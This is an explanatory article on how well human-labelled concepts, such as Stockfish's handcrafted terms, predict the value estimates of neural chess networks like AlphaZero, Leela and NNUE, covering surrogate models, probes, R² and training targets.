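# How much of a superhuman chess network's evaluation human-labelled concepts explain

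## Chess evaluations, named concepts and the question of what is left over

Nearly all chess engines, the programs that play and analyse chess, combine a search, which tries out sequences of moves, with an evaluation function, which gives a position a number for how well one side stands. For decades programmers wrote evaluation functions by hand, as formulas with terms any club player would recognise, such as material, mobility and king safety. The strongest engines now get the number from a neural network, whose weights have no such names. Researchers have tried to reconstruct the network's number from the old terms. They compute the terms for a large set of positions, fit a simple model that predicts the number from them, and measure how close the predictions are. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is the central study of this kind.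 It was carried out mostly at DeepMind and Google, with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik as a co-author.

### What an evaluation is for

No chess engine can play out every continuation to the end, because a common lower bound on the number of possible games is 10^120. The engine has to stop its search at positions where nobody has won yet, and it uses an evaluation function to score them in place of a final result.

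A static evaluation scores a position without trying any moves. A search-backed evaluation scores it by exploring continuations, evaluating the positions at their ends and carrying those scores back to the original position. The two can differ greatly in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black can take White's queen in reply, a static count of the pieces puts White a queen ahead, while a search one move deeper shows that material is equal.

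### A formula of named terms inside alpha-beta search

Stockfish is a free, open-source engine, first released in 2008, which a community of volunteers develops. Up to version 11 it relied on a handcrafted evaluation, a scoring formula that programmers write as a combination of named terms. In outline:

score = w₁ × material + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × king safety + …

Each term is White's figure minus Black's, and its weight w sets how much it counts. The unit is the pawn, so +1.00 means White has an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Material is usually the largest term, because by convention a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, while the positional terms together seldom add up to more than one pawn.

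The engine applies the formula at the ends of the lines it searches and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta search skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Suppose the engine has found a move that guarantees White +0.5, then finds that Black has a reply to a second move that leaves White at −1.0. It can drop the second move without examining Black's other replies, because this reply already makes it worse than the first. Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to spend less effort on unpromising moves, and *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022) describes these in detail. It searches further while captures are still going on, so that it rarely applies the formula in the middle of an exchange.

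In 2020, Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a network fast enough to replace the handcrafted formula in evaluating the positions at the ends of millions of lines. Maharaj and colleagues explain that it was trained to predict the score the old formula gave after a moderately deep search. Stockfish used both for a while, until its developers deleted the handcrafted evaluation in July 2023. The old terms can still be used to measure positions, because anyone can run the old code on a position and read off its mobility score.

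### A self-taught network inside Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules. Its network takes in the current position, the seven positions before it and a few details such as castling rights, and produces two outputs in a single pass. One is a probability for each possible move. The other is the value estimate, a number between −1 and +1 that forecasts the game's result for the side to move. A value close to +1 means a likely win, and a value close to −1 means a likely loss. Training pushes this number towards the results of the self-play games. After training, the network computes it without search, and nobody specifies which features of a position the network should consider.

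AlphaZero chooses moves by using the network in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each round of the search starts from the position on the board and follows a path of moves, preferring those that have scored well so far and those that the network rated as probable but the search has seldom tried. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the value estimate to update the average score of every move along the path. After a set number of rounds, the engine plays the move it has visited most. In DeepMind's early tests, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against some 70 million for Stockfish, so it could use far more computation to evaluate each one.

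This difference in design affects any comparison between the two evaluations. Stockfish's formula could ignore pending captures because the search around it resolved them. AlphaZero's search may use the network to evaluate a position halfway through a queen trade, where a forecast that ignored the coming recapture would be badly wrong.

In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat the Stockfish of its day, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. DeepMind never released the program or its weights. In 2018, volunteers set out to reproduce it as Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine with the same kind of search and the same two outputs. By 2022, according to Maharaj and colleagues, Leela had far surpassed AlphaZero's strength. Its developers have since switched to a transformer architecture and now train most of their networks on data from earlier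 self-play runs.

In 2026, Stockfish won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known contest between engines, for the twelfth season in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41; Leela, the usual opponent, came third and missed the final. When the Stockfish team announced version 19 in September 2026, it reported that a strong Leela network had rescored all of the hundreds of billions of positions in the training data. Stockfish's current evaluation therefore relies substantially on Leela's value estimates and would be a poor source of independent, human-written terms. The handcrafted versions remain the natural place to look for those.

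All these engines play far above human level, but they use search to do so. The value estimate alone is the network's quick forecast, and the engine's playing strength doesn't guarantee that any single forecast is right.

### Concepts as functions from positions to numbers

To compare a network's number with human ideas, someone has to turn the ideas into numbers too. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that a person specifies in advance and that maps each position to a number. Their simplest example is the bishop pair, which chess players generally count as a small asset:

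c(position) = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

Other concept programs return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as a mobility score. The number a program returns for a position is a concept label.

The definition is so permissive that it also covers a value estimate, which is a function from positions to numbers. The bishop pair is a human concept because people named it and a programmer could write it down. The label is cruder than the idea behind it. A strong player knows that two bishops are worth more on an open board than behind locked pawns, but the label returns 1 in both cases. When a concept label fails to predict something, the player's own concept may therefore still be adequate.

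### Two directions of prediction

With labels in hand, researchers can fit models in two opposite directions.

A surrogate model takes the concept labels of a position and predicts the value estimate. McGrath and colleagues, who do not use that name for it, fitted a model of this form:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the labels, the w's are fitted weights, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number into the range −1 to +1, as the last step of AlphaZero's value calculation does.

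AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 blocks of computation, and each block produces 16,384 intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model, typically a weighted sum, that predicts a concept label from the activations of one block.

Probing studies and surrogate-model studies are easy to confuse because both conclude that a network and a concept "correspond". If a probe recovers the bishop pair accurately, the network encodes that information in a form that is easy to read out, but its value estimate might not depend on it. A surrogate model predicts the value estimate itself from concepts such as mobility and king safety, but it may predict well even if the network arrives at the estimate by some other route. Surrogate models are therefore the better tool for measuring how much of an evaluation human concepts explain, and probes can help to interpret the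 result.

### R² and the residual

The usual measure of success for either kind of model is R², the coefficient of determination. It compares the model's squared errors with those of the laziest possible forecast, which gives every position the average value:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average, and negative for a worse one. The share explained is R² on positions not used for fitting, since a flexible enough model can reproduce the positions it has already seen without capturing anything general. The residual at each position is the true target minus the model's prediction. The target is the value estimate for a surrogate model and the concept label for a probe.

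Four invented positions are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose a surrogate model uses only one label, the material balance in pawns from the point of view of the side to move, and predicts 0.2 for each pawn of advantage. (The example leaves out the tanh to keep the sums simple.)

| Position | Material balance | Value estimate | Prediction | Residual | Residual squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
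| A | +3 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| B | +1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| C | +2 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | −3 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.28. The four value estimates average zero, so their squared deviations from the mean are their squares, which add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.49 = 1.00. R² is therefore 1 − 0.28/1.00, or 0.72.

Nearly all of the missing 0.28 comes from position C, where the side to move is two pawns up but the network forecasts a slightly worse than even result, perhaps because that side's king is exposed. If adding a king-safety label lowers the label-based prediction for C to 0.0 and leaves the others unchanged, the squared residuals fall to 0.04 and R² rises to 0.96, even though the network is the same. The unexplained share always depends on the set of labels and the kind of model used to predict the network's evaluation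 from them.

The same 0.72 could have come from four equal misses of about 0.26 each, with no odd position among them. To find what a model missed, one has to look at the individual residuals. It helps to keep their signs, because the minus sign at C shows that the value estimate is lower than material would suggest. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer preprint of the same study, uses "residual" for the squared difference, which doesn't show the direction of the miss.

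### Why the leftover is hard to read

Researchers had already found traces of human concepts in neural networks, such as units in image classifiers that respond to recognisable objects. But those networks learned from data that people had produced, and people had also chosen the classifiers' categories, so the human concepts may have come from the training data. AlphaZero's network learned without human games. If its evaluations still follow material, mobility and king safety, the most likely reason is that tracking them helps to win at chess.

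There is reason to expect some overlap between human concepts and a network's evaluation, because a queen controls more squares than a pawn whoever is playing, and any system that learns to predict results will have to reflect that somehow. Full overlap is much less certain, because human concepts have to be simple enough to teach and to apply at the board, while a large network has no such constraint. McGrath and colleagues considered the answer important. If strong networks work in ways that are nothing like human concepts, explanations of them in human terms may be little more than rationalisations. If there is a resemblance, closer study could reveal chess patterns that people have missed.

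A value of R² alone cannot show that the unexplained share measures patterns the network has learned and people have not. McGrath and colleagues list several other reasons why a probe may fail: the errors may be noise, the information may be absent from the activations, or the restrictions on the probe may keep it from using information that is there. They also allow for a "difference of opinion", in which the network and the author of a label weigh the same feature differently. Surrogate models have similar problems. In addition, their target is a forecast, which can be wrong, so part of what human concepts fail to predict may be the network's own mistakes.

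A high score can also mislead, because a label can predict the value estimate just by varying with something else the network computes. A side with more pieces usually has more moves, for example, so a mobility label will partly predict the effect of material on the estimate even if the network does not use mobility.

The part of the evaluation that a surrogate model leaves unexplained may therefore include familiar concepts that the labels omit or compute crudely, combinations of concepts that a weighted sum cannot express, and regularities that nobody has yet labelled. It may also reflect the consequences of captures and threats a move or two ahead, information from the earlier positions in the network's input, and errors in the network or the fit. A more flexible model trained on the same labels should capture the combinations of known concepts, and pending captures should produce large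 residuals in positions where a piece is about to be taken. Unlabelled regularities are harder to identify because they look like noise until someone finds a way to describe them.

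## Choosing the concepts: what Stockfish's handcrafted terms measure

Most of the evidence on how well human concepts predict a chess network's evaluation comes from two studies, which both took many of their labels from Stockfish's handcrafted formula. McGrath and colleagues used version 8 to study AlphaZero. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used version 14.1 to study Stockfish's own NNUE. The names of the formula's terms only roughly describe what they measure, and one term, "winnable", depends on the sum of all the others.

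The numbers below come from the Stockfish 12 source code in the Debian Linux archive. They are in the program's internal units, and a pawn is worth a little over 200 units in the endgame. Most bonuses have one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, written in that order, as in 48/27.

### The twelve older terms

**Material** adds up the pieces' fixed values, adjusting each value for the square the piece stands on. **Imbalance** compares how many pieces of each type the two sides have and includes the bonus for the bishop pair.

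**Pawns** scores the pawn structure. It deducts points for weaknesses such as doubled pawns (two on the same file) and isolated pawns (no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file).

**Knights**, **bishops**, **rooks** and **queens** measure how well each type of piece is placed. A knight gets 56/34 for an outpost, an advanced square that a friendly pawn protects and no enemy pawn can attack. A bishop loses points for friendly pawns on squares of its own colour. A rook gets 48/27 on a file without pawns and 19/7 on a file with only enemy pawns. The queens term has one rule, a penalty of 56/15 when an enemy rook or bishop would attack the queen if a piece between them moved.

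**Mobility** counts the squares that each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks, excluding those that enemy pawns control and some that friendly pieces occupy. A table converts the count into points. For a knight in the middlegame, going from one available square to two adds 41 points, while going from seven to eight adds only 5. The programmers evidently thought avoiding a trapped knight mattered more than improving an active one.

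**King safety** scores the pawns around the king, then adds up a danger count from enemy attacks on nearby squares, weakly defended squares and checks that the opponent could safely give on the next move. One safe rook check adds 1,084, and the absence of an enemy queen subtracts 873. The middlegame penalty is the square of the count divided by 4,096, so a count of 1,000 gives a penalty of 244 points and a count of 2,000 gives 976. Several threats together therefore produce a much larger penalty than the sum of their separate penalties. The count also includes the difference in mobility between the two sides, so the king-safety label contains a little of the mobility label.

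**Threats** gives points for attacks on enemy pieces. A bishop's attack on a queen is worth 79/162, less than a pawn, because the search handles the capture itself. **Passed pawns** rewards pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, from 9/28 on the second rank to 277/260 on the seventh, adjusted for the distance of the kings and obstacles ahead. **Space** counts a side's safe squares on the four central files, from its second to fourth ranks, and weights them more heavily when that side has more pieces to use them. Its endgame value is zero.

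### From separate terms to one score

Each White-minus-Black difference has a middlegame and an endgame version, which the program combines:

phased value = p × middlegame value + (1 − p) × endgame value

The weight p falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. In an invented position with p = 0.75, White has an extra pawn, which is a passed pawn on a3, and a rook on an open file. White's knight can move to six squares and Black's to two, but White's king is more exposed. White's knight scores 22/17 for mobility and Black's scores −12/−31, a difference of 34/48. The material and king-safety figures are made up, and the other bonuses come from the Stockfish 12 code.

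| Term (White minus Black) | Middlegame | Endgame | Phased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | +130 | +210 | +150.00 |
| Rooks | +48 | +27 | +42.75 |
| Mobility | +34 | +48 | +37.50 |
| King safety | −120 | −10 | −92.50 |
| Passed pawns | +15 | +31 | +19.00 |
| The other seven terms | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Running total | +107 | +306 | +156.75 |

White is ahead by about three-quarters of a pawn. If the same differences arose with fewer pieces on the board, at p = 0.25, the running total would be +256.25, mainly because an exposed king matters much less in an endgame. A phased label therefore includes the programmers' view of how a feature's importance changes during the game.

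Stockfish 8 gives most terms for White, for Black and as the difference between them, each with a middlegame, an endgame and a phased value. McGrath and colleagues therefore got 93 Stockfish labels from twelve terms and a total. They concentrated on the differences and reoriented them to the side to move, as AlphaZero's network does with the board.

### "Winnable" depends on who is ahead

The thirteenth term, which is in Stockfish 14.1 but not in the list from Stockfish 8, estimates how easily the side that is ahead can convert its advantage. Pálsson and Björnsson describe it as scaling down the score in endgames known to be hard to win. In the source code, it can also increase a lead, and the program can compute it only after adding up the other twelve terms.

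The calculation begins with a count that the code calls complexity:

complexity = 9 × passed pawns + 12 × all pawns + 9 × outflanking + bonuses − 110

Outflanking is the distance between the kings in files minus their distance in ranks. The formula adds 21 if there are pawns on both wings, 24 if either king has crossed the middle of the board, and 51 if only kings and pawns remain. It subtracts a further 43 if outflanking is negative and all the pawns are on one wing.

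Suppose the position in the table has eleven pawns, spread over both wings, and kings on g1 and g8. The kings are on the same file and seven ranks apart, so complexity is 9 + 132 − 63 + 21 − 110 = −11. So far, the calculation doesn't depend on which side is ahead.

The program then checks the sign of the running total. White leads by 306 in the endgame version, so a complexity of −11 reduces the lead to 295, and the winnable label is −11. If Black led by 306 with the same kings and pawns, the label would be +11. In the middlegame version, the program adds 50 to complexity and uses the result only if it is negative. Here the result is +39, so White's lead stays at 107. With only the endgame version changed, the phased score falls from 156.75 to 154.

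With all sixteen pawns on the board and both kings on their home squares, complexity is +40, and the program adds 40 points to the endgame score of whichever side is ahead. The label therefore has the same sign as the running total when the term increases a lead and the opposite sign when it reduces one. The code limits the adjustment so that it can't turn one side's advantage into the other's.

A second step multiplies the endgame score by a scale factor, where 64 means no change. The factor is 22 when each side has only a king, pawns and one bishop, the bishops are on opposite colours, and the stronger side has one passed pawn. An endgame score of +200 then falls to about +69, which contributes −131 to the label. In such endings, the label is close to −0.66 times the endgame score.

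A later version of Stockfish's *evaluate.cpp*, from 2022, follows the same rule. Stockfish 14.1 came out between the two versions, so its winnable term almost certainly worked this way too. An excerpt from a version of the formula, reproduced by the University of Vermont, also shows the dependence. The code adds up the other terms in a variable called v and passes v to the winnable function at the end.

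This is a serious drawback in a surrogate model. The winnable label contains information about the sum of material, mobility, king safety and everything else, in a form that a weighted sum of the other twelve could not reproduce. Any credit given to the label may belong to the score as a whole, which affects how to divide the credit among the terms. The excerpt includes a switch for leaving winnable out, so researchers can report a fit with and without it. They could also use complexity as a separate label, since it describes the position without reference to who is ahead.

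### What the sum can check

Pálsson and Björnsson chose a linear surrogate model partly because the handcrafted terms add up to the handcrafted evaluation by design. Researchers can therefore test the labels by using them to predict Stockfish's own total before using them to predict a network's evaluation. Every weight and the R² should be close to 1.

A poor result would point to a mistake in the pipeline. The program prints its terms from White's point of view but, during play, returns its score from the point of view of the side to move, so a missing change of sign would affect about half the positions. Someone might also confuse middlegame values with phased ones or, from version 12 onwards, take the network's score for the handcrafted one. In those versions, the line headed "Final evaluation" usually comes from the NNUE network, and the handcrafted score appears on a separate line.

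Pálsson and Björnsson divided the credit for predicting the handcrafted evaluation among its thirteen terms, and the contributions added up to 1.000, so their labels pass the test.

The match need not be exact for every position. Stockfish 12 rounds the score towards zero to a multiple of 16, so the 154 in the example becomes 144, and then adds a small bonus for the side to move. During play, it also shrinks the score as moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. In Stockfish 8, any adjustment not listed as a term would appear in this test as a gap. Softpedia's *What's new in Stockfish Chess Engine 19062709 Development* includes an August 2018 note on a function called initiative(), with the same constant of −110 that later appears in winnable, so the idea predates the name "winnable".

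Some positions need separate treatment. Stockfish prints no terms when a king is in check. For certain combinations of pieces, it uses a specialised endgame function instead of the ordinary terms, which are then all zero even though the score is not. The test would reveal those cases but miss another shortcut. If material and pawn structure already put one side about seven pawns ahead, Stockfish 12 stops early and never computes mobility, king safety or the remaining positional terms. Those terms are zero and the total also omits them, so the sum still matches. A surrogate model would handle these zeros as if the two sides were equally mobile and their kings equally safe.

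### Versions, and the end of the handcrafted evaluation

McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8 over newer versions so they could relate their findings to the observations in *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan that compares Stockfish 8's play with AlphaZero's in detail. Pálsson and Björnsson used 14.1 because it was the latest release at the time. It also contained a handcrafted evaluation and a network, so they could compare the two within one engine.

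Marek Soszynski, a user of the TalkChess forum, dated the removal of the handcrafted code from the development version to 11 July 2023 in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) dates a follow-up cleanup of the remaining code to 13 July. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* preserves the developers' explanation. They had kept the code through five releases, hoping it might provide further inputs for the network or the search, but it never did. They still considered it "probably the best of its class", but by then it made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code and had become unimportant for playing strength. It was used only to evaluate positions nearly decided by a large difference in material, where its speed was useful.

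The 2020 and 2022 files differ in many small ways, although the developers' note describes the code as "frozen" since the arrival of NNUE. The bonus for a passed pawn on its second rank changed from 9/28 to 2/38. A penalty for a rook behind its own blocked pawn replaced a bonus for a rook on the same file as a queen. These changes are minor compared with the addition of winnable, but they make labels such as "Stockfish's king safety" or "Stockfish's rooks" imprecise without a version number.

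The difference between twelve and thirteen terms matters more. Unlike Stockfish 8's set, Stockfish 14.1's full set includes a term computed from the running total, so the shares of a network's evaluation that the two sets explain are not directly comparable, even for the same network and positions.

### The 116 concepts written for AlphaZero

Stockfish's terms are broad. For example, a single number for threats may combine a dozen different attacks. McGrath and colleagues therefore programmed 116 narrower concepts of their own, many with separate versions for the side to move and the opponent.

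Some labels mark tactical patterns. A knight fork, for example, counts if an unpinned knight attacks two pieces of higher value, even if the opponent can take the knight. Other labels record whether a particular type of piece is pinned to its king, whether a side can capture the enemy queen, and whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if the side to move had to pass. Another label is a material count that uses the conventional piece values and ignores where the pieces stand.

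Another group, on files and bishops, includes control of an open file, connected rooks, the bishop pair and the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a lone bishop. The pawn-structure labels cover doubled, isolated and passed pawns, pawn islands (groups of connected pawns) and the isolated queen's pawn.

Most of these labels are easier to interpret than Stockfish's terms because they describe facts about the board. The exception is a family of labels that record whether a capture on a given square "had happened" on the next move of the game the position came from. Two identical positions from different games could receive different labels, so these labels are not functions of the position under McGrath and colleagues' own definition.

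Printed descriptions can be unreliable too. McGrath and colleagues' table defines a doubled pawn as a file with "one or more" pawns of a colour, which would apply to almost every position. The corresponding entry in Pálsson and Björnsson's table repeats the description of the bishop pair. Both errors are probably in the tables, not the programs, so the code is a safer source for reproducing the labels.

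McGrath and colleagues used the 116 concepts mainly for probing. To predict AlphaZero's value estimate, they used the broad Stockfish terms and differences in piece counts. Pálsson and Björnsson, by contrast, tried a small set of narrow labels in a surrogate model, including the bishop pair, isolated pawns and open files. They left out Stockfish's material and imbalance terms because these overlap with piece counts and the bishop-pair label.

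### One engine's opinions

A critic could object that this measures agreement with Stockfish and has little to do with human chess knowledge. Few players would put a number on a knight's eighth available square, and players don't learn to square a danger count and divide it by 4,096.

McGrath and colleagues largely accept the point. They call their choice of Stockfish 8 "in itself arbitrary", since other engines and versions would give different labels, and add that no grandmaster's judgement is equivalent to Stockfish's. They distinguish concepts that record a fact, such as an open file that both sides contest, from those that also contain a judgement. A poor result for the threats term could mean that the network does not detect the threats, or that it detects them but values them differently from Stockfish. Their narrower labels help to separate these explanations, because probes recovered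 whether a queen could be captured and whether mate was threatened much more accurately than Stockfish's overall threats score. The researchers concluded that the network does compute threats, but that either it values them differently or a simple probe cannot read out all of the information.

That is a reasonable answer for probes, but it is less helpful for surrogate models that use only the broad terms. Fitting such a model can change how much king safety counts as a whole, but it cannot correct the label if Stockfish gives too many points to a safe rook check and too few to a weak pawn shelter, because the programmers fixed those proportions. This matters in practice because Pálsson and Björnsson found that, in positions where the handcrafted evaluation and NNUE favoured opposite sides, the handcrafted version often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack on the king by a rook or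 queen.

However, experts tested and tuned these concepts after writing them, according to Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation*. They used Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays thousands of games between versions of the engine. Comments in the 2022 source code estimate that, within the king-safety formula, the deduction when the enemy queen is gone adds about 24 rating points to playing strength, and the difference in mobility adds about half a point. But these tests measure how well a number works alongside Stockfish's other terms and its search, not what an open file or a safe check is worth in general. A network with a different search could reasonably assign these features different values.

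Researchers could reduce the problem by splitting the terms into their parts. The Chessprogramming wiki describes an interactive Stockfish Evaluation Guide that shows the tree of subterms for any position a user enters. If a surrogate model received pawn shelter, weak squares and safe checks as separate labels, their relative weights could be fitted to the data, and the result would depend less on the programmers' judgement. But there would be more overlapping labels, which would make it harder to tell how much each one explains.

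## Choosing the value to explain: network output, search score or game result

Once researchers have their concept labels, they need to decide which value the labels should predict. A position from a game between engines has at least three: the network's output, the search score and the game result. Suppose White is to move in a sharp middlegame and the network gives the position a value of +0.10. The engine searches for a few seconds, finds a sacrifice that works and raises the score to +0.45. Fifty moves later, White blunders in the endgame and loses, so the result is −1. These three values contain different information and different amounts of chance.

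### Three targets and their noise

The value estimate contains only what the network can work out from its input in a single pass. Repeating the calculation gives the same number, so the surrogate model's target has no random error. Part of the number may still be specific to one network. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, warns that NNUE training runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce networks of measurably different strength. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on a second AlphaZero training run and found that concepts developed in a very similar way, but the two networks may still disagree on individual positions. A regression on the value estimate measures how much of one network's judgement the concepts reproduce, including its quirks and mistakes.

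The search score also uses evaluations of positions that could arise later. It depends on the length and method of the search. In Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the score of a move is the average evaluation of all the positions searched beneath it. Suppose a search visits one move 70 times with an average of +0.40, a second 20 times with +0.10 and a third 10 times with −0.50. The average for the position is +0.25, although the engine will play the first move, which scores +0.40. Alpha-beta search returns only the score of the best line. Two engines with identical evaluation functions could therefore give different search scores. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, does not use the plain average because a sizeable fraction of the lines explored in small searches are exploratory. A regression on the search score measures how well concepts visible on the current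 board predict the engine's evaluation after search.

The game result is by far the noisiest of the three because it depends on everything that happens after the position, including later blunders. Suppose the side to move wins 50% of games, draws 30% and loses 20% from half the positions in a sample, and the win and loss rates are swapped for the other half. The average result is +0.3 in one group and −0.3 in the other. A model that predicted these averages exactly would still have a mean squared error of 0.61, because every game ends in +1, 0 or −1. The variance of the results is 0.70, so the best possible R² is 1 − 0.61/0.70, or about 0.13. If the target were a value estimate of +0.3 or −0.3, the same predictions would have an R² of 1.

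A regression on game results measures how well concepts predict who wins, and even a low R² may be close to the highest achievable. A sensible benchmark is the network's own R² on the same results. If the network's value estimate reaches an R² of 0.12 and the concepts reach 0.09, the concepts have captured most of what the network can predict.

The amount of noise also depends on the players. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a win, draw or loss. The networks were right for about 89% of positions from Leela's games against itself and about 63% of positions from human blitz games. Noise may not explain the whole gap, because frequent draws may make engine games easier to guess. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, a player in a hopeless position still wins an estimated one time in 40, or perhaps draws one time in 20. Ten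 thousand positions from 100 games contain only 100 results, so statistics that treat the positions as independent exaggerate the amount of evidence, a problem also raised in the notes.

### AlphaZero and Leela learn from results

AlphaZero learned its value estimate from game results, the noisiest of the three targets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains that when a self-play game ends, the training program labels every position in it with the result, adjusting the sign for the side to move. An opening position and an endgame position 60 moves later therefore get the same label. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this can slow the learning of values, because each position supplies its own target for the move probabilities but the whole game supplies only one independent result.

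The game result has no systematic error, because its average over enough games from a position equals the expected score for the players concerned. The network can't memorise millions of games, so it learns what tends to happen in similar positions, and its output is much smoother than the results it was trained on. That output forecasts how AlphaZero, using search, would score against itself, not the result of perfect play or the score two humans could expect.

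Training on a search score would give less variance than training on the game result but more bias, because the search's estimate can be systematically wrong. *BRExIt* (2022), a study of game-playing agents that model their opponents, averages the two. This reduces the variance, since positions from one game no longer share a single target, but introduces some bias. In the sharp middlegame above, the averaged target would be about −0.28, halfway between +0.45 and −1.

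Published accounts disagree about what Leela's network is trained to predict. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, an explainer from 2021, describes it as learning from positions that deep searches had evaluated. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, describe both outputs, the move probabilities and the value, as learning to match the search. However, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, write that the move probabilities learn from how often the search visited each move, while the value output learns from the final result of the game. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give the same account of Leela's released transformer. So do Monroe and colleagues, who trained that network, which makes the game result the better-supported target for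 the value output in recent networks.

Some Leela runs may still have trained on a blend of the game result and the search score. Cyanogenoid (2018), a member of Leela's development team, wrote in *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* that the project should soon add the search score to the result as a training target. Cyanogenoid favoured an average of the two because a network that learned only from its own searches might reinforce its own errors until its values became meaningless. Leela's networks also come from separate runs with their own settings. Run T80, for instance, started in April 2022 from a network already trained on run T79's data, according to Leela Chess Zero's notes. Anyone who uses a Leela network as a target should name the exact network and check its run's settings for a blend.

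Even a value trained only on game results depends on who played the games. Monroe and colleagues trained a new network on self-play games from an April 2024 run, in which an older network searched 600 positions per move. The new network's value estimate therefore forecasts games between copies of the older one. Miłosz and colleagues then trained the released network further on games it played without search, moving each value towards the network's own estimate one move later, so the fine-tuned version forecasts weaker play.

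Leela's networks produce probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Miłosz and colleagues combine them into one number by adding half the draw probability to the win probability. Doubling this number and subtracting 1 puts it on AlphaZero's scale. Combining the probabilities loses information because a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both become 0. Bishops on opposite colours make draws more likely, so they could alter all three probabilities while leaving the combined number almost unchanged. A surrogate model that predicts only this number would then assign little importance to that concept.

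### NNUE learns mainly from search scores

Stockfish's trainer lets users choose how to mix search scores and game results through a setting that Sobczyk describes, called lambda. At 1.0 the network learns only from search scores, at 0.0 only from game results, and in between from a proportional mix. The sample command sets lambda to 1.0 and uses a data file whose name ends in "d9", which presumably means the searches were nine moves deep, counting each side's move separately.

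A copy of the trainer's code, *lightning module*, shows the steps. The program first converts a search score s into an expected result between 0 and 1:

expected result = ½ × [1 + σ((s − a)/b) − σ((−s − a)/b)]

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and a and b are constants. The first σ behaves like the probability of a win and the second like the probability of a loss, so the formula again gives a win full credit and a draw half. With invented constants of a = b = 300, a score of 300 means a 50% chance of winning and a 12% chance of losing, for an expected result of 0.69. The program then blends in the actual result:

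target = λ × expected result + (1 − λ) × game result

If λ is 0.75 and the game was drawn, the target is 0.75 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.64. The code can also change λ gradually during training.

Game results can influence the network even when λ is 1. Sobczyk describes a filter that randomly drops positions whose search score is inconsistent with the game's result. The filter helps with some datasets, usually ones that include Leela's data.

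The search scores can also come from an engine other than Stockfish. Connor McMonigle wrote in the TalkChess thread *NNUE training set generation* that Leela had labelled most of the positions used to train the Stockfish 14 network. Pálsson and Björnsson studied the next release, 14.1, so their NNUE target probably reflected a good deal of Leela's evaluations, compressed into a much smaller network.

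### How search knowledge gets into a static output

Suppose a white knight can fork Black's king and queen on the next move. A handcrafted formula might give White a few points for the knight's mobility. A deep search finds that White wins the queen for the knight and returns a score of about +6. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output for the position before the fork closer to +6. After many such examples, the network gives a high score to positions with that arrangement of knight, king and queen, without searching ahead.

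Learning from results has a similar effect with more noise. AlphaZero used search in its training games, so the side that had the fork would usually find it and go on to win. The position before the fork would then appear mostly in games which that side won.

A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search can then produce better games and scores for training the next network. Cyanogenoid compared training on search scores to knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to match a stronger teacher. Here the teacher is the network with a search of 800 positions, and the student is the same network in a single pass. In an experiment with a separate, larger teacher, distillation closed about half the gap in errors between an ordinary small network and the teacher.

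Puzzle tests suggest that the value estimate reflects a lot of tactical knowledge. Monroe and colleagues had their strongest network evaluate the position after every legal move and choose the move with the best value. It solved 97.2% of 10,000 puzzles this way, compared with 93.5% when it played the move it rated most probable. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles where a Leela network found the solution partway through its computation but ended up preferring another move. In 97% of them, the value output gave a better winning chance after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Both tests include a one-move search, because the network evaluates the position after the candidate move. But many of the solutions are longer than one move, so the values must reflect more than the material on the board.

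The value estimate is a static evaluation because the program tries no moves to compute it, but much of what it encodes comes from searches run during training. Stockfish's programmers also tuned their formula by playing games with search, but a formula with a dozen broad terms can encode little of what those searches found.

### Quiescence search and the hanging queen

When Stockfish's main search reaches its depth limit, it runs an extra search, called a quiescence search, that follows captures, and often checks and promotions, until the position is quiet. At each step, the side to move can also stop and accept the current score, because capturing is usually optional.

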